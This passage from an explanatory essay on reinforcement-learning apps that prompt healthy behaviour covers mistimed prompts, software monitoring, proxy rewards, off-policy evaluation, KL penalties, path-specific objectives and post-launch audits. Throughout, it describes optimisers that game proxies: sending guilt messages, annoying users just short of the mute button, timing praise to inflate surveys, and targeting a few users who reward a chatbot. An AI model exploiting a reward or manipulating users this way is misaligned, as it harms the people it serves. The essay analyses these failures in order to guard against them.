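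Trella and colleagues also simulated the trial with a separate learner for each person. Average brushing quality was 69.4 seconds, against 69.7 with pooling, a difference too small to matter for dental health. They left the planned analysis of whether prompts improved brushing to later work. Their results are field evidence that the algorithm distinguished between some states, but they provide little evidence about whether it helped people.

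*Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) later analysed the timing of 3,319 prompts sent to 69 participants. In 1,808 cases the person brushed in the same half of the day as the prompt, and in 47.6% of those cases they had brushed before it arrived. About a quarter of all prompts were therefore too late for the session they were meant to improve. The app had scheduled them using the brushing times people reported when they joined, and never updated those times.

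Late prompts also make prompting look less effective than it is. If a timely prompt adds 20 seconds of brushing, a late one adds none, and about a quarter of prompts are late, the algorithm will estimate an average benefit of about 15 seconds. It may then send fewer prompts, although it should send them earlier instead.

Gullapalli and colleagues developed a method that predicts when each person will brush and schedules the prompt earlier if the prediction is uncertain. Among the 20 people who had finished a follow-up trial by April 2026, the new method placed the prompt within three hours before brushing 59% of the time, compared with 49% for the times people had reported. The comparison may favour the new method because these people received its prompts, which could have shifted their brushing towards the new times. Better timing is also only a proxy for better brushing.

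According to Gullapalli and colleagues, the app in the follow-up trial sends a prompt with a fixed probability of 0.5 and learns only when to send it. Veeva's registry summary, *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*, instead describes learning that adjusts timing, frequency and content. In that summary, the control group receives standard brushing feedback without the coaching. This comparison could show whether the whole coaching package improves brushing, but it would not isolate the benefit of learning. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* lists a planned enrolment of 230 people and a completion date of September 2027.

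### Monitoring the software

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the first trial's team watched for faults. Staff checked a dashboard daily, and the software sent emails when it detected a problem. The most serious faults were probabilities outside their permitted range and an unreasonable number of prompts, and neither occurred.

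Lesser faults did occur, and the team had prepared fallbacks for them. Each morning the system stored a schedule of prompts for all of a person's remaining days. The algorithm crashed twice, affecting 23 and 24 people, and each time the app followed the last stored schedule. If the system could not build a schedule, it sent a prompt with 50% probability. Early in the trial, staff noticed that very few people had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but the program that passed on its decisions had run before all the schedules were ready and sent out blank ones.

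This is good field evidence that monitoring can catch broken software. But none of these checks could detect that a quarter of prompts came too late, because the software sent those prompts as its designers intended. Finding the mistake required comparing the prompts with what people were doing.

### Surveys, delayed outcomes and several measures

The LowSalt4Life 2 trial shows why designers often settle for a reward that is easy to measure. Its algorithm receives a reward when people open a low-salt app. Gonzalez and colleagues considered asking people about their food choices as they made them, but expected the questions to be a burden, many answers to be missing and the rest to be unreliable. They also expected app opening to become a weaker proxy if the programme succeeded. Someone who has learned to choose low-salt food no longer needs the app, but the algorithm still scores not opening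 it as a failure. The team accepted that the algorithm might send too few prompts late in the programme.

Once a fortnight, on a Sunday, Ruth's app could show her a few of its messages and ask whether she wants more like them. It should pick the messages at random, so that she also judges ones the algorithm rarely sends. Her answers would measure what she wants on reflection more directly than taps or steps do. But if they became the reward, the app could learn to send praise on Saturdays to get better answers the next day. Choosing the survey date at random, outside the algorithm's control, would make this harder.

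Delayed outcomes, such as average steps after three months, can reflect tiredness and displaced evening walks, but they can also improve because people leave. Suppose half of a programme's users walk 4,000 steps a day and half walk 8,000, for an average of 6,000. If harsh messages drive away half of the less active group, the average among those who remain rises to about 6,670, although nobody walks further. To avoid this error, the company would have to keep measuring everyone who started, including people who deleted the app.

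Combining several measures makes it harder for the app to gain by exploiting a flaw in one of them, but the result still depends on how they are weighted. Suppose the planning message adds 100 steps and Ruth rates it 8 out of 10, while a guilt message adds 250 steps and she rates it 3. If each rating point is worth 20 steps, the guilt message scores 310 and the planning message scores 260. A floor of 6 on her ratings would rule out the guilt message, however many steps it added. But the app would then gain if it could raise her rating of that message to 6, even by wearing down her objections.

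### Optimising the final outcome

Wolf and colleagues avoid the daily reward altogether. Their method takes data from a completed trial and estimates which policy would have produced the best result at the end, such as Ruth's fitness on day 90. The policy's probability of sending a prompt depends on the current state through a list of weights, $\theta$. For each $\theta$, the method estimates the average final outcome:

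$$\psi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[Y\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{q_t^{\theta}(A_t,S_t)}{\pi_t(A_t\mid H_t)}\right]$$

$Y$ is a person's final outcome. The denominator $\pi_t$ is the probability that the trial chose the action the person received, given their history $H_t$, and $q_t^\theta$ is the probability that the candidate policy would have chosen it. People whose prompts happened to resemble the candidate's choices get more weight. The analyst then looks for the $\theta$ with the highest $\psi(\theta)$, without having to pick a discount factor or assume that steps after lunch lead to fitness.

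The product has one factor for each decision, which is a problem when there are many decisions. Suppose a trial sent prompts with probability 0.5 on each of 90 noons, and the analyst wants to evaluate a policy that sends them with probability 0.6. Each factor is only 1.2 or 0.8, but after 90 multiplications a few people have very large weights. Data from 1,000 people then carry roughly as much information as data from 29 people who had followed the new policy. For a policy that sends prompts with probability 0.8, even a billion people would not be enough.

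Wolf and colleagues reduce this problem by mixing the candidate policy with the one the trial used:

$$q_t^{\theta,\alpha}=\left(\tfrac{t}{T}\right)^{\alpha}q_t^{\theta}+\left[1-\left(\tfrac{t}{T}\right)^{\alpha}\right]\pi_t$$

When $\alpha$ is zero, the mixed policy is the same as the candidate policy. A larger $\alpha$ keeps early decisions closer to the trial's own policy. With $\alpha=2$ in the example, the probability of a prompt is 0.525 at noon 45 and reaches 0.6 only on the last day. The 1,000 people now provide about as much information as 480. But the analyst is evaluating a slightly different policy, whose early prompts hardly differ from the trial's. If frequent prompts in the first month are what wear people out, the evaluation could miss it. The method uses the data to choose an $\alpha$ that balances the error from limited information against the error from evaluating a different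 policy.

The support for this method is mostly mathematical, including proofs about how its estimates behave in large samples. The method also depends on choosing a good final outcome to optimise. A policy chosen to minimise Ruth's weight on day 90 might favour messages that make her skip lunch.

### Limits on the optimiser

Designers can also limit how hard the system optimises, whatever its reward. These limits give some protection even when the reward is wrong in a way nobody has noticed.

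| Limit | Protects against | Benefit given up | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted message bank | Harmful wording that no one has read | Wording written for one person | In use in PEARL, which did not test it against unrestricted wording |
| Cap on prompts | Frequent interruption | Extra help on a bad day | In use, since Oralytics allows at most two decisions a day, but the trial compared no other cap |
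| Bounds on probabilities | Settling too early on one action, and logs that analysts cannot use | Always taking the action that looks best | Field use in HeartSteps, which also sent prompts to people who did not respond |
| Staying close to a trusted policy | Sudden moves to untested behaviour | Large improvements on the trusted policy | Mostly theory and simulations |
| Stopping early | Harm from pushing a proxy too far | Later gains, if the proxy is still reliable | Theory and worked examples |

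A message bank may also limit repetition. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* explains that Oralytics records each message it delivers, so that a person is highly unlikely to receive the same one twice. This should help people stay interested for longer, though it makes it harder to learn which individual messages work for whom.

Limiting the probability of each prompt is weaker than capping the number of prompts per day. With five decision points a day and a maximum probability of 0.8, an available user could still receive all five prompts on about a third of days.

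Staying close to a trusted policy usually means subtracting a penalty for departing from it. In a bandit, designers can choose the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \pi(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\lambda}$$

$\pi_0$ is the trusted policy, and KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the app's policy closer to the trusted one. For example, the trusted policy might send guilt messages 2% of the time and split the rest equally between planning messages and silence. If the app estimates that guilt messages add 300 steps and planning messages add 100, it sends guilt messages 18% of the time with $\lambda=100$ and 66% of the time with $\lambda=50$. The penalty limits the shift towards guilt messages but doesn't prevent it, so removing them from the message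 bank is safer if the designers already know they are harmful. The penalty is more useful against harms the designers have not thought of.

Stopping early needs a signal from outside the reward, since in the prompt-count example engagement kept rising after Ruth's benefit had peaked.

### Removing the reward for one causal route

Designers sometimes object more to how a message works than to how often the app sends it. For such cases, *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes that designers name a "delicate" part of the world that the system should not use as a means to its reward. They then train the system only on the effects of its actions that do not pass through that part.

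For Ruth's app, the delicate part could be guilt. A simple causal diagram has two routes from a message to her steps:

$$\text{message}\to\text{remembering to walk}\to\text{steps}$$

$$\text{message}\to\text{guilt}\to\text{steps}$$

Let $M(a)$ be the chance that Ruth remembers to walk after action $a$, and $G(a)$ her guilt on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose her expected steps are $400+250M+50G$. An ordinary learner scores each action with this formula. The path-specific version replaces $G(a)$ with $G(0)$, the guilt she would have felt if the app had sent nothing.

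| Action | Chance of remembering | Guilt | Expected steps | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| Planning message | 0.8 | 1 | 650 | 650 |
| Guilt message | 0.6 | 5 | 800 | 600 |

The ordinary learner picks the guilt message, while the path-specific learner picks the planning message. The path-specific learner would still get reward for steps the user takes because the guilt message reminds her to walk, but not for the 200 steps that come from making her feel worse.

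To calculate that score, the designers need to know how many steps each point of guilt adds. Randomising messages shows that the guilt message adds 300 steps, but not how many of them come from guilt and how many from remembering. If the designers estimate 10 steps per point when the true figure is 50, they subtract only 40 steps from the guilt message's score. The score becomes 760, and the app chooses that message again. It makes the same choice with any estimate below 37.5 steps per point.

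A good estimate requires a measure of guilt and a way to rule out other causes of both guilt and walking. For example, a bad night might make Ruth feel guiltier and walk less, which would make guilt seem less effective than it is. The diagram also has to be complete. If the message works through fear of losing a streak but the diagram includes only guilt, the system is still rewarded for causing that fear. When effects last for days, the designers must also remove the reward for guilt that carries over to later decisions.

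Even with perfect knowledge, the app could still make Ruth feel guilty, because the method removes the reward for causing guilt but adds no penalty for it. If the guilt message raised her chance of remembering to 0.9, its path-specific score would be 675 and the app would send it. By contrast, the penalty on induced preference shifts scores choices against reference preferences. In a stop-smoking programme, blocking the route through motivation could remove the reward for the change the smoker wants.

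Path-specific objectives are a theoretical proposal. They are most promising where designers can specify and measure the unwanted path, which is hard to do in an app that observes only steps and taps.

### Checks after launch

Some failures appear only once many people have used a system for months. Each of the following checks can reveal a different one.

| Check | Failure it can reveal | Evidence |
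|---|---|---|
| A lasting group without prompts | The programme no longer helps, or never did | Field: PEARL's control group, for 60 days |
| An outcome kept out of the reward | The proxy rises while something people care about falls | Field: the Twitter audit found a gap between engagement and stated preference for political tweets |
| Results by subgroup | A gain on average hides harm to a few | Simulation: chatbots learned to target the 2% of users who rewarded it |
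| User controls | Prompts are unwelcome even though they work | Field: 54 people in StayWell texted "stop" |
| Reward reports | The operator has changed the aim, or never justified it | Proposal |

The company needs a group that receives no prompts to separate the app's long-term effect from the effects of the seasons and users' own plans. A company with 100,000 users could withhold prompts from 5,000. If daily steps vary between people as much as they did in PEARL, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be about 30 steps, small enough to detect an effect of 150. With 400 users and prompts withheld from 20, the standard error would be about 480 steps, too large to detect that effect. The people who receive no prompts miss any benefit from them, so the company should tell them about the arrangement and set a date to review it.

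The outside outcome might be Ruth's evening steps or a survey about her lunches. It stays useful only while nobody optimises it. If managers keep whichever version of the app scores best on the survey, they have made the survey part of the reward, even though the algorithm never receives the results. An independent team could withhold one measure from managers until the yearly review.

A policy can harm some users even when its average effect is positive. If 98% of users gain 1 unit of benefit and 2% lose 20, the average gain is still 0.58. Breaking the results down by age and sex may not show who is harmed, because the app may be responding to something nobody recorded, such as loneliness. Reviewers could instead group people by how the policy would treat them, for example by how often it would choose a guilt message. They should compare each group with people in the no-prompt group for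 whom the policy would have made the same choices.

A mute button gives Ruth immediate relief, and a sudden rise in its use can alert the company to a problem. Low use is harder to interpret, since people may not find the button or may delete the app instead. If the algorithm loses reward whenever somebody presses the button, it may learn to send prompts that annoy people, but not quite enough to make them press it. The button should therefore stop the prompts directly, and the company should count its use separately from the reward.

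Gilbert and colleagues propose reward reports because many of the risks of reinforcement learning come from how designers specify the task, before the system has produced anything to inspect. In a report, designers would record what feedback the system uses, which measures they considered, why they chose its states, actions and rewards, and when they must revise the report. The intended readers are trade regulators, standards bodies and civil society organisations.

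The report for Ruth's app would state that the reward is her step count in the half hour after noon, that evening walks don't count and that nobody measures the effect on her lunch. The company might also commit to reviewing the reward if the app shows no gain over the no-prompt group after six months. If the company later switched the reward to subscription renewals, an up-to-date report would disclose the change. But the company writes the report, so an auditor would need to check it against the code and the stored probabilities.
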